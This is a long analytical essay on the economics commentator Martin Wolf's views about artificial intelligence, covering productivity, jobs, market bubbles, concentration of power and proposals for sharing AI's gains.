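# Martin Wolf on the economics and risks of artificial intelligence

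## Who Martin Wolf is and what he has written about AI

Martin Wolf (born in London in 1946) is a British journalist and the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, the London business newspaper. He studied at Oxford and in 2019 received the Gerald Loeb Lifetime Achievement Award, an American prize for business journalism. Most of his columns deal with growth, trade and finance, and their effects on politics. Since 2023 he has also written about how artificial intelligence is likely to affect output and jobs, who will own the gains, what it may do to democracy, and whether governments can control it. He acknowledges that he is not a technologist. He has developed his views on the subject in public and has changed his mind on some major points.

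### The book behind the columns

Wolf published *The Crisis of Democratic Capitalism* in early 2023, just before he turned to AI. In a passage that the sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes in *The enshittification of (political) economy*, Wolf begins the book's economic argument with productivity. When it rises fast, everybody can become better off, unless inequality also rises very quickly. When it stagnates, as in Italy for two decades and Britain for about 15 years, some people's living standards can rise only if other people's fall, which Wolf calls a zero-sum economy. He argues that politics then becomes a fight over who gets what, the losers stop trusting the system, and democracy weakens.

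The slowdown he has in mind is a large one. Advanced economies raised their labour productivity by around 2 per cent annually during the 1990s, but have managed only some 0.8 per cent over the past decade, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*. Output per hour doubles in 35 years at the 1990s rate, but takes 87 years at the more recent one.

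So by Wolf's own reasoning, a technology that revived productivity would be good for democracy, provided his condition about inequality was met. Carrigan suspects that many centrists see AI as a kind of magic that would let the rich keep getting richer while everyone else's living standards held up, which would spare centrists a fight over distribution. This criticism does not fit Wolf very well, because he was already worrying about "more powerful monopolies and plutocrats" in his AI column of May 2023.

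Wolf is an old-fashioned liberal. Talking to the economist Paul Krugman in June 2025, he picked Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* as the most important novel of the 20th century and said his own views are like those of its liberal humanist, Settembrini.

### The economic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff used to bake 800 loaves in a shift and now bake 1,000, their labour productivity has risen by a quarter. Over the long run, labour productivity largely determines how fast average pay can grow.

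It can rise for two rather different reasons. The bakery may have bought another oven, or it may have found a better way to use the ovens it has. Total factor productivity is the economists' attempt to isolate the second: it is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The usual calculation weights capital and labour by their shares of national income:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

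Suppose output and the capital stock both grow by 3 per cent, hours worked grow by 1 per cent, and capital's share is one third. Labour productivity then grows by about 2 per cent. Total factor productivity grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 per cent, and the remaining 0.7 points come from each worker having more equipment. Wolf calls total factor productivity "the best measure of technical progress", but it is a residual, so it also includes measurement errors. The distinction matters for AI because building data centres adds to a country's capital, and that alone can raise labour productivity before the technology has improved anything in the rest of the economy.

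A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that most of the economy can use and that changes how people organise work. Krugman describes how electricity changed factories in *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, the transcript of their 2025 conversation. The old mills had six storeys, cramped corridors and a steam engine in the basement, all arranged to lose as little power as possible. Electric motors suited sprawling single-storey buildings with wide aisles, but owners had to rebuild, and often move, to get the benefit. Wolf estimates that the whole process took about 40 years.

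He uses the term loosely and has stretched its meaning over time. In May 2023 he used it to explain why AI is harder to regulate than a drug, which targets only the human body and is meant only to cure. In January 2025 his examples ranged from the taming of fire to the computer. By June 2026 he thought AI was more than "just any" technology of this class, because it might replace human intelligence.

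The last two terms describe effects on workers. Automation replaces them in a task, while augmentation makes their work more valuable or creates new work. Payroll software that does a clerk's sums is automation. Software that lets an architect try out twenty designs in a morning is augmentation, although it may also automate the job of the assistant who used to draw them. Wolf took the distinction from a paper by the MIT labour economist David Autor and co-authors. He draws from it the finding that innovation creates new kinds of work only when it complements jobs rather than replacing them.

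### The AI columns

Wolf was already sceptical about technology in general when he began writing about AI. In a 2015 article, he expected new technologies to raise productivity only modestly. Ten years later, he acknowledged that he might finally turn out to be wrong.

Wolf's *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* (May 2023) appeared about five months after the release of ChatGPT. It opens with the fall in Britain's horse population, which was 3.3 million in 1900 and has since dropped by around three quarters. He thought people would not go the same way, partly because they have votes. He returned to the subject after the World Economic Forum at Davos, in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (January 2025). In June 2025 the newspaper released *The Wolf-Krugman Exchange: AI Hype vs Reality*, an episode of his podcast with Krugman. In it he mentioned that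 he had just been writing about copyright and AI, and that he had recorded another podcast with Autor.

Wolf's most sustained treatment of AI is a series of three columns published in successive weeks of June 2026: *A guide for the perplexed on AI*, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* and *We have to manage the AI revolution*. In September 2026 he supported slowing the technology down, in a column that the Irish Times published as *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI*. In 2023 he had written that nobody would halt it.

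| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* | Jobs, productivity, and why a technology with so many uses resists regulation |
| January 2025 | *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* | Faster science and its price, after hearing the heads of two AI laboratories at Davos |
| 25 June 2025 | *AI Hype vs Reality* | Conversation with Paul Krugman on jobs, the lessons of electricity, and tech fortunes |
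| 3 June 2026 | *A guide for the perplexed on AI* | Whether AI is a boon, a bane or a bubble |
| 10 June 2026 | *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* | The dangers, and a proposed US–China "disarmament treaty" for AI |
| 17 June 2026 | *We have to manage the AI revolution* | Liability, testing, global rules and sharing the gains |
| September 2026 | *'I told you so' will be too late when it comes to AI* | Why slowing innovation is right, though hard in practice and in politics |

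### How he argues

Wolf opens the June 2026 series by asking how someone like himself, who "knows next to nothing about artificial intelligence", should think about it. He admits in that first column that his reference to Maimonides is half a joke. The comparison is that even the greatest sage cannot fully understand God, so failing to understand AI is no reason to stop trying. He is also modest about whether artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) is close, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind maintains, writing "I have no idea".

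Instead, he relies on studies for the economics: Autor's paper and a Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023, a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger in January 2025, and an International Labour Organization survey in June 2026. For the technology, he relies more on listening to people. At Davos he sat in on two public interviews, with Hassabis and with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He told Krugman that Hassabis was "somebody I've got to know quite well".

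That second kind of source needs more care than the first, because both men run companies that build and sell AI. Wolf's January 2025 column repeats without challenge Hassabis's claim that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had done a billion years' worth of doctoral work. Hassabis's figure comes from multiplying 200 million proteins by about five years each. That assumes that every protein would have been worth a student's five years, and that a prediction is equal to a structure measured in the laboratory. Wolf is harder on Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". As a test, he asks whether an AI that knew all of physics up to 1906, and nothing later, could come up with general relativity.

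His oddest source is ChatGPT. In the first June 2026 column, he reports going back and forth with the chatbot to list ten benefits and ten harms of AI. The benefits include better healthcare, faster science, far higher productivity and education at scale. The harms include loss of human control, new pathogens, mass unemployment, and vast power in the hands of "monsters". Yet eight months earlier, at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, he told a Chinese reporter that AI analysis of economic processes was "pretty boring", as Wu (2025) reports in *Beyond Algorithms*.

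ChatGPT did not give Wolf his main worries about AI. His 2023 column had already named faked information, overmighty monopolies, mass surveillance and the manipulation of politics, and his January 2025 column had named hostile states and terrorists. Nothing in the lists has a size or a probability, so the electricity bill of data centres gets the same weight as a man-made plague. Wolf calls both lists "entirely plausible" and then concludes that AI is "existential", but that conclusion depends entirely on how likely the worst items are, which the lists don't show.

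Experts have so far not agreed on AI's economic effects. Krugman remarked in 2025 that with a little searching he could find an expert to tell him whatever he wanted to believe about them, and Wolf too had noticed very different views among experts. This presents some difficulty for Wolf, who works by consulting authorities. In his column of 17 June 2026, he sets the evidence for a slow and limited effect on jobs against the investor Vinod Khosla's certainty of a fast and enormous one. He declines to choose between them, and writes, "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency." This is a sensible rule for acting under ignorance, and it spares him from having to say who is right. But he still needs some idea of what readiness costs, because whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost, and a liability law costs a good deal less than a halt to research.

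### May a non-expert judge?

Some readers have told Wolf that he has no right to comment on AI because he is not an expert. Others have told him that society must take whatever technology offers, because growth comes from technology. In his column of 10 June 2026, Wolf replies to both that a democracy is "a shared political project", so everyone in it has a right to help debate how to manage dangerous new technologies. He argues that this was true of the atomic bomb and is also true of AI, whose consequences will be more complex and also perilous. He adds that if the "tech titans" ever had a right to settle such things themselves, they lost it through the damage social media did to the young and to sound information.

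This is hard to fault as a claim about who may decide. An engineer knows better than a voter how a model works, but that expertise doesn't give the engineer authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, or who should pay when something goes wrong. Even some of the titans agree. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that it would not be right for a few laboratories to make the most consequential decisions about the future, as a columnist reports in *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*. The same columnist doubts that the public will use its right to take part, noting that Altman drew a third as many Google searches in a month as the footballer Mohamed Salah. That is thin evidence, since people can worry about AI without looking up Altman, but the right will have little effect if few people use it.

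Wolf also doesn't address whether people with a right to decide will decide well. His remark about social media gives a reason to distrust the owners of technology companies, but many of the specialists who study AI's dangers have no stake in those companies. He could have made more use of his comparison with the atomic bomb. Americans had no say in building it because the project was secret, and they learned of it only after Hiroshima. Congress then spent months arguing over who should control atomic energy, and in 1946 gave the job to a civilian commission instead of the army. Few members of Congress can have understood fission. They didn't need to understand it to choose between civilian and military control, but they did need physicists to tell them what the material could do and how long a monopoly on it might last.

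The questions Wolf raises about AI divide in the same way. It is for citizens to decide whether a company should be able to act through software with no accountable human behind it, and his view on that counts as much as any programmer's. But how easily a given model could help someone make a pathogen is a factual question, and his opinion on it is only as good as his sources. In the third June column, he proposes that new AI software should pass a testing regime something like the one for medicines. That would keep the two kinds of question separate, since legislators decide that a drug must be safe and effective, and specialists determine whether a particular drug is.

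Wolf's reply does not answer the remaining readers, who think society should embrace technology for the sake of growth. He argues about who should get to choose, but these readers can grant every citizen a vote on AI and still think it would be foolish to vote to slow it down. Wolf has more need than most to address their argument about growth, because his book ties the health of democracy to rising productivity, and slowing AI may mean giving up some productivity growth.

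## What Wolf expects AI to do to productivity, jobs and markets

The loss from slowing AI would be large only if AI would otherwise make economies much more productive. For years, Wolf doubted that digital technology did much to raise productivity.

### Productivity

Wolf states this doubt most fully in *Same as It Ever Was: Why the Techno-Optimists Are Wrong*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2015. In the extracts in Let's Talk Books and Politics' *Evaluating the Future* (2015), he relies on figures from the economist Robert Gordon. US output per worker grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1891 and 1972, but by only 1.4 per cent a year from 1972 to 1996. Growth returned to the old rate between 1996 and 2004, as businesses took up the internet and email, then fell to 1.3 per cent a year from 2004 to 2012.

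The optimists Wolf had in mind, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, replied that the statistics leave out much of what people get from the internet, because Wikipedia and Skype are free. In the passage that Afflictor's *Who Really Cares About The Internet When One Considers Clean Water* reprints, Wolf agrees, but says this was at least as true of earlier inventions. He asks who really cares about the internet "when one considers clean water and flushing toilets".

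This argument is better than it looks, because if statisticians have always missed a good part of the value of new things, the omission can't explain a slowdown unless they now miss more. To close the gap between 2.3 and 1.3 per cent, the unrecorded benefits would have had to grow by an extra 1 per cent of output every year. Szudejko (2015), who summarised the essay for the CFA Institute in *Same as It Ever Was*, complained that Wolf's conclusions rest on assumptions and not on systematic evidence. The complaint is fair to the part about toilets, which is a judgement about what matters to people, but less fair to the part about Gordon's numbers.

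Wolf (2016), in *Economic growth is neither inevitable or steady*, still warned readers not to assume "an easy return to the long-lost era of dynamism". By January 2025 he thought that the next few years "might at last prove me wrong". He remained cautious, citing in the same column a paper by Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger in which AI's effect on productivity could be modest or very large. In June 2026, in the column reposted as *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble*, he went further, citing an analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research body, which suggests that AI is already producing a huge "hidden" jump in US output. In 2015 he had rejected this kind of argument from optimists because electric light also brought gains that nobody recorded. The same objection applies to the new claim, because AI's unrecorded gains would have to be larger than electric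 light's, and he doesn't show that they are.

Wolf's 2023 column took its estimate of the eventual gain from Goldman Sachs, whose analysts thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, might add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, though they were unsure when. Over ten years, that would raise output per hour about 16 per cent above what it would otherwise be. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to add only about 0.1 points to annual growth over the next few years. If that lasted ten years, the gain would be 1 per cent. Goldman's figure would more than reverse the slowdown that worries Wolf, while Acemoglu's would make little noticeable difference.

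Wolf's main reason for patience is that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity. The estimate comes from the economic historian Paul David, who was trying to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. If AI follows the same course, the gain could be as large as Goldman forecast but come decades later. When Wolf put this to Krugman in 2025, Krugman said he ought to agree in principle but was seeing something different. Factory owners had been slow to electrify because they had to rebuild, he said, whereas firms were rushing to install AI before anyone had proved it useful. He now had to take extra steps to switch it off in his search engine. Wolf replied that AI is cheap to try, since anyone can ask it the sort of question that used to go to a law clerk.

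Krugman's observation doesn't invalidate the precedent, because reorganising around a technology takes longer than buying it. A law firm can give every employee a chatbot in a week, but it will need much longer to work out who checks the answers and how to charge for an hour's work that now takes five minutes. Krugman has since stopped comparing AI to a fashion. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls it "certainly not a passing fad", but insists that nobody knows how it will affect the economy.

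Programmers adopted AI early, and their experience suggests where its productivity gains stall. In his column of 17 June 2026, Wolf reports a finding by his *Financial Times* colleague John Burn-Murdoch that AI has increased the supply of apps without a matching increase in their use. Output has also risen more in the early stages of writing software than in finished products. Harford offers two general reasons to expect such limits. A complicated product is sometimes only as good as its weakest part, so an AI program that writes well for weeks and then makes a career-threatening error still needs supervision. And when one activity becomes very productive, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. Farming is now about 1 per cent of the US economy, so doubling its productivity would free only half of one per cent of the country's resources.

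Brynjolfsson nevertheless believes that the gains have begun. Early in 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025, roughly twice the average of the previous decade, after revised figures showed far fewer new jobs than first reported while output kept growing. That exceeds Gordon's 2.3 per cent for the great age of invention, but Gordon's figure is an average over 81 years. Productivity can also jump without AI, for instance when nervous employers stop hiring and demand holds up. A surge may also fade, as the one that began in 1996 did after eight years.

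Some recent growth also reflects spending on AI rather than anything AI has yet done. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. His calculation doesn't subtract imported equipment, so it overstates what the investment added to the US economy. What it did add would count towards GDP even if the data centres turned out to be useless, so it's still uncertain whether Wolf was wrong in 2015.

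### Wolf's test of genius

The hope of much faster growth rests largely on machines that make discoveries. Wolf's test for such a machine is to derive general relativity from the physics known in 1906. The date is a good choice because Einstein did not see the link between gravity and acceleration, on which he built the theory, until 1907. He had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A machine would still have to recognize that Newton's account of gravity needed replacing, and then find the link to acceleration itself.

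AI has since done things in mathematics that few people expected when Wolf wrote. In July 2025, less than six months after his column, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics.

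Wolf's doubts about a "country of geniuses" look weaker after that. Still, he asked for something different from solving a set problem, where somebody has already written down the question and others can check the answer. Nobody set Einstein general relativity as a problem, and because no proof could show that it was true of the world, astronomers had to test it by photographing an eclipse.

Wolf didn't think the economic effects depended on passing the test. He found it plausible that so much problem-solving capacity would speed up the growth of knowledge, and so economic growth, even if it didn't count as genius. But the step from knowledge to economic growth is a long one. A theorem doesn't by itself raise output per hour, and a new medicine needs years of trials however quickly a machine designs it.

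### Jobs

Wolf compared workers with horses well before his 2023 column. In *Jobs and the machine*, Waechter (2018) quotes an earlier column in which Wolf asks whether people will become "as economically irrelevant as horses". Brynjolfsson and McAfee ask the same question in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*.

Britain's horse population fell from 3.3 million to about 800,000 because lorries could do the haulage for less than it cost to feed and stable a horse. Owners had no reason to keep working horses or breed more, and the horses that remain are kept for recreation. For the same to happen to people, their work would have to be worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Predicting this is a much stronger claim than predicting that machines will take over many tasks, or even that whole jobs will disappear faster than new ones arise, though people often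 confuse the three.

The main dispute is over how many tasks AI will take over. Goldman's analysts, in Wolf's summary, thought that AI could automate 18 per cent of the world's work, with office staff, lawyers, architects and engineers the most exposed and builders among the least. In his *Financial Times* column of 17 June 2026, Wolf also cites a less alarming finding from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. It concluded in 2025 that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of jobs are in the most exposed group.

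Wolf comments that 3.3 per cent "does not seem a huge disruption", but about 3.5 billion people have jobs, so that share is some 115 million. The figure is also a global average, which farmers and street traders pull down. Goldman expected larger effects in rich countries, where most of Wolf's readers live. Exposure is a judgement of what the technology can do at the time, so a figure from 2025 goes out of date quickly.

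At the other extreme, Wolf quotes Khosla, who is "certain" that AI will do 80 per cent of the valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs. If all jobs counted equally, that would be 64 per cent of the work. The only evidence Khosla offers is his four decades of studying new technology, and he has money in AI companies. Wolf leaves out what Khosla expects to happen next. In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), which the website Kritik Bakis reposted, Khosla predicts that AI will make it easy for 50 million Americans to work for themselves by 2035. AI would do their accounts and marketing, and customers would pay extra for the human touch. So even in the most drastic forecast Wolf cites, people are replaced far less completely than horses were.

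History mostly contradicts the idea that jobs run out. David Autor and his co-authors found that most of today's workers are in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Krugman gives the example of coal mining in the United States, which employed more than half a million miners just after the Second World War. By 2000 the country was producing more coal with 85 per cent fewer miners, and mass unemployment had not followed. Alarming forecasts have a poor record too. According to the Oxford Martin School, Wolf's 2015 essay *Same as It Ever Was* featured a 2013 report by Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne, which judged that computers put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, job losses on that scale have not happened.

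According to Autor's work, the new jobs before 1980 were mostly in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then they have been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. Over the past four decades, automation has also been destroying demand for labour faster than before, while augmentation has not been creating it any faster, so the two will not necessarily balance.

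Wolf worries particularly about graduates. When he went to university, 5 per cent of his generation did so. In Britain the share is now 40 per cent, because the kinds of jobs that AI threatens have grown. He fears "downward mobility of the middle and upper-middle classes". He and Krugman pointed out that the Luddites, who smashed machines in the early 19th century, were skilled men with a position to lose. Krugman also saw a possible benefit. On the street where he grew up, plumbers lived alongside middle managers like his father and earned about as much, and he thought AI might bring that back.

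In June 2025 both men had noticed that jobs for new graduates were becoming scarce, but neither could say how much of this was due to AI. Two studies offer some evidence. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), examined the payroll records of millions of American workers. Among those aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while older colleagues kept their jobs. The losses came mainly where AI automates work and much less where it augments it, as one would expect from Autor's distinction. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. The results are compatible, since employers can stop hiring beginners without changing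 the pay or hours of existing staff. Together the studies support Wolf's fear for graduates more than any fear of general unemployment, though both predate the AI agents that impressed him in 2026.

Playing devil's advocate with Krugman, Wolf asked whether the marginal product of much of the workforce might end up not much above subsistence. A worker's marginal product is what that worker adds to output, and in textbook economics it sets the wage. Krugman thought history made this unlikely. In slides on the Bank of England's website, the economist Anton Korinek gives a reason why history might be a poor guide. He argues that in the industrial age people could build more machines but could not quickly produce more workers. Labour was the bottleneck, so each new machine made workers more valuable. If AI can do the work itself, companies can produce labour too, and nobody will pay an accountant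 £30 for an hour's work that a machine does equally well for £2.

Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so it will pay to leave them the work at which machines are least superior. This is true, but it guarantees only that there will be some work at some wage, and horses had a comparative advantage too. A better answer is that the argument these economists are responding to assumes that machines can do nearly everything, including plumbing, and that customers don't mind whether a person does it. Wolf made an exception in 2023 for "being human and caring as humans do", and many people already earn their living that way. Korinek doesn't claim to know how soon any of this might happen. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), whose title quotes him, reports that hundreds of economists admit much the same.

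Wolf points out that people, unlike horses, have votes. This matters for whether they can claim a share of the income that machines produce, not for what their work is worth.

### Markets

Investors have bet enormous sums that AI will be profitable. In June 2026, Wolf asked whether this was a bubble. A week later, in his next column, republished in The Irish Times, he summed up his answer as "up to a point".

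Wolf distinguishes two kinds of bubble. In the first, something important is happening, but markets can't estimate the returns, so investors push prices too high and many firms go bankrupt when prices collapse. The railway booms of the 19th century ended this way but left tracks behind, and the dotcom bubble left fibre-optic cable. In the second, no important development lies behind the boom. The Mississippi and South Sea bubbles of the early 18th century were of this kind, and they ruined some people but changed little. Wolf tentatively places AI in the first group, with the railways.

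Part of his evidence is that AI companies are making money. People often compare Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, with Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet and whose shares soared in the dotcom bubble. Wolf notes that Cisco's net income only doubled in the two years to July 2000, while Nvidia's earnings have risen sharply along with its shares. Dolan's *AI can be both a bubble and a breakthrough* quotes an analyst who said Nvidia was trading at about 33 times its expected annual earnings and thought it considerably better value than Cisco had been. Dolan adds that the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, took about 15 years to regain its dotcom peak.

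The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia's earnings come from other companies' spending on data centres. They show that its customers believe in AI, which was not in dispute. Wolf concedes that the earnings may not last once the investment surge subsides. His railway precedent also has a weakness, because Victorian tracks stayed useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated within years. A crash would leave behind buildings, power lines and know-how, along with a lot of ageing hardware.

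Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the crash is coming. He argues that the productivity gains will be too small to justify the spending, and that the predicted "white-collar bloodbath" will not happen because AI creates new tasks as it replaces old ones. Much of the revenue needed to justify the investment has to come from what customers save on wages, so the expected profits may not come if workers keep their jobs.

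But AI could transform the economy and still be a terrible investment. The Financial Times article *Are bubbles good, actually?* cites an estimate that American companies kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. Wolf's two kinds of bubble therefore do not quite match the pair in *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025), in which technology executives contrast a "good" industrial bubble with a "bad" financial one. Thornhill thinks both are probably happening at once. Wolf asks whether a bubble will leave anything useful behind, which is a poor guide to whether shareholders will make money.

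In June 2026 Wolf also mentioned Anthropic's fast-growing revenue as one reason for the huge valuations that investors expected in the coming flotations. Such valuations can change quickly because they rest on guesses about a distant future, which can be too low as easily as too high. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, or almost $600 billion, after a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors. Wolf wrote that week that such surprises "are not surprising" with new technologies, because knowledge spreads. Nine months later Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, far more than before the fall.

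## Why Wolf fears concentrated power and unaccountable machines

A company worth $5 trillion makes some people extraordinarily rich, and Wolf worries about what they can do with the money. In his January 2025 column he warned that successful AI might lead to "techno-feudalism", with wealth even more concentrated, depending on how society responded. He applied the word to power and influence as well when he talked to Krugman that June. Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek economist who popularised the term, thinks capitalism has already ended, because the owners of digital platforms live by charging rent for access to them. Wolf means only that a few technology owners may come to hold wealth and power comparable to a feudal lord's.

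### From data centres to politics

Wolf never sets out the whole argument in one place, but it can be assembled from his remarks to Krugman and his June 2026 columns. Advanced AI needs enormous investment, and only a few firms, most of them established in technology, have both the money and the know-how. If AI succeeds, their owners will take much of the gain and can spend some of it on politics, so that governments listen to them more than to voters. In his *Financial Times* column of 17 June 2026, Wolf warned of "an autocratic overthrow of democracy" and added that it was already happening.

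In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar path in more detail, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies a separate, lenient set of rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country or a firm by cutting off software it can't do without.

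AI needs a lot of capital. Krugman pointed out that although it deals in information, it requires giant server farms and huge amounts of power. He wondered how much of the technology companies' strength came from being there first and how much from having money to invest. This matters to Wolf's argument because, if money is enough, high profits will attract others who have it. Wolf noticed that Apple, for years the most valuable technology company, was hardly taking part in AI, and that OpenAI was a new firm, though one with links to Microsoft. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, is newer still. The established companies have not kept newcomers out, but they have supplied much of the newcomers' money and computing power.

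Wolf also raised the case of DeepSeek with Krugman. If economies of scale had no limit, an AI company's costs per unit would keep falling as it grew, and the biggest company could always undersell the rest. Wolf thought the sudden arrival of a cheap Chinese model suggested that there might be a limit. Carvalho likewise concedes that his account of market power depends on how easily and cheaply rivals can catch up. If they can do it within months, the leaders will struggle to charge much for last year's model, however much it cost to build.

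Krugman, by contrast, attributed the great technology fortunes mainly to network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Shoppers go to Amazon because everybody else does, and Krugman still works in Excel because everyone knows how to use it. He did not know whether AI would strengthen such advantages, and thought it might weaken them by helping people buy quickly from smaller sellers.

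This doubt has some merit. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash gains little from its millions of other users, and can try a competitor's the next day. Software that converts any file into any other would also make it easier to leave Excel. But an assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for five years would be hard to replace, and companies will no doubt try to make replacing it harder.

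Krugman's hope that AI will narrow the pay gap between graduates and manual workers is a weaker answer to Wolf, because it concerns only inequality among workers. A plumber and a lawyer could end up earning the same while both became poorer relative to the people who own the machines.

Competition among AI companies would not remove the danger to democracy either, because part of Carvalho's argument does not depend on how many companies there are. He argues that throughout history the rich have depended on other people's labour, and states have needed large populations to produce and to fight. If machines could do both, the elite would have less reason to pay for public education or support people who had lost their jobs. This is also the best reply to Wolf's comforting remark that people, unlike horses, have votes, since votes are worth less when those in power can manage without the voters.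 But the argument requires machines far more capable than those that put a few junior lawyers out of work, including robots that can police a city.

Money can influence politics well before that. According to Krugman, the cryptocurrency industry accounted for something like 40 per cent of corporate spending on the 2024 American election, although he thinks it has no economic value. AI companies could likewise use inflated share prices to buy influence, even if the productivity gains never came.

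The example also makes it harder to blame AI for an overthrow of democracy that is "already happening". In the same column, Wolf admits that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will change the economy, so it can hardly have caused much of the damage yet. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues more convincingly that inequality came first. He thinks AI would probably have done limited harm in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy. But it has arrived in a country where wealth is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, and where the rich have already won low taxes on capital and weak protection for workers. On this view, inequality makes AI more dangerous, and AI may then increase inequality. Much of the cure would be ordinary tax and competition policy, which governments could adopt before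 they know what AI will do.

Krugman allows that AI might provoke a revolt against the oligarchs. In *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no other technology so hated by both left and right. In a poll he cites, even a quarter of Republicans disapproved of President Trump on the issue. Trump nevertheless called concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and opposed any regulation, and as of September 2026 voters had not changed his mind.

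### Sharing the gains

Wolf says "a good part of the increased income and wealth must be shared", but he doesn't name a tax or a rate, or say who should receive the money. He also treats income and wealth together, though sharing them would have different effects. A monthly payment to every citizen would relieve poverty but leave the same people in control of the companies. If Wolf is mainly afraid of the owners' political power, he needs to explain how sharing would reduce it.

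Vinod Khosla, the investor whose jobs forecast Wolf quotes, is much more specific. In the article that Kritik Bakis reposted, he proposes that after 2028 the United States should tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, at the same rates as ordinary income. The top rate on wages is 40.8 per cent, while the tax code favours investment income, according to the *Financial Times* article *In the age of AI, the US must rethink the taxation of labour and capital*. Khosla expects the change to raise about $400 billion a year. The money would first replace part of the income lost by people whose work AI has affected. The rest would refund the federal income tax of some 75 million Americans who earn less than $75,000. They pay about $75 billion between them, so the average refund would be $1,000. An earlier version of his proposal, reported by Fortune (2026), would have exempted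 everyone earning under $100,000.

After 2030 Khosla would add a 20 per cent levy on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers, which he thinks would raise another $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years. Prospect magazine points out that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Revenue from both taxes would replace about 5 per cent of that, although Khosla expects AI to do most of the work.

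*Prospect* is too gloomy in arguing that the cost of replacing lost pay would quickly exceed the wealth that AI creates. Wages that a company stops paying go to its shareholders, to its AI supplier or to its customers as lower prices, so unless output falls, the income still exists and some government could tax it. Collecting that tax is difficult because capital gains tax is normally due only when the owner sells, and a founder can live for decades by borrowing against unsold shares. Khosla's reform would therefore have the least effect on the fortunes that most worry Wolf. It would also do nothing for a clerk in Leeds or Manila who lost a job to an American company's software, and Wolf doesn't say whether the sharing should cross borders.

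Others propose that the public own part of the AI companies. Khosla also suggests a national investment fund that holds shares in them, to follow the taxes he proposes. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the leading companies, payable in shares. Trump told reporters that a public stake "would be a beautiful thing", as Axios reported in *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had been urging the idea on the administration for a year, and people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. The administration was already taking shares in companies of all kinds, and by July 2026 it had announced investments worth $26.7 billion in 30 of them, according to research cited in The Salt Lake Tribune's *This is a terrible way to address the risk of A.I* (2026).

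The *Financial Times* opposed Trump's plan in an editorial, *Trump's AI fund idea is good politics, but bad economics*, which Al Bayan (2026) published in Arabic. The editorial said that Sanders's tax was closer to nationalisation and would probably fail in the courts, and that buying the shares at market prices would add to an already large national debt. That left voluntary gifts of shares, which companies would most likely make to please an administration that was willing to reward its friends and hurt its opponents. It also warned that once every American held AI shares, the government would come under pressure to rescue the companies in a crash.

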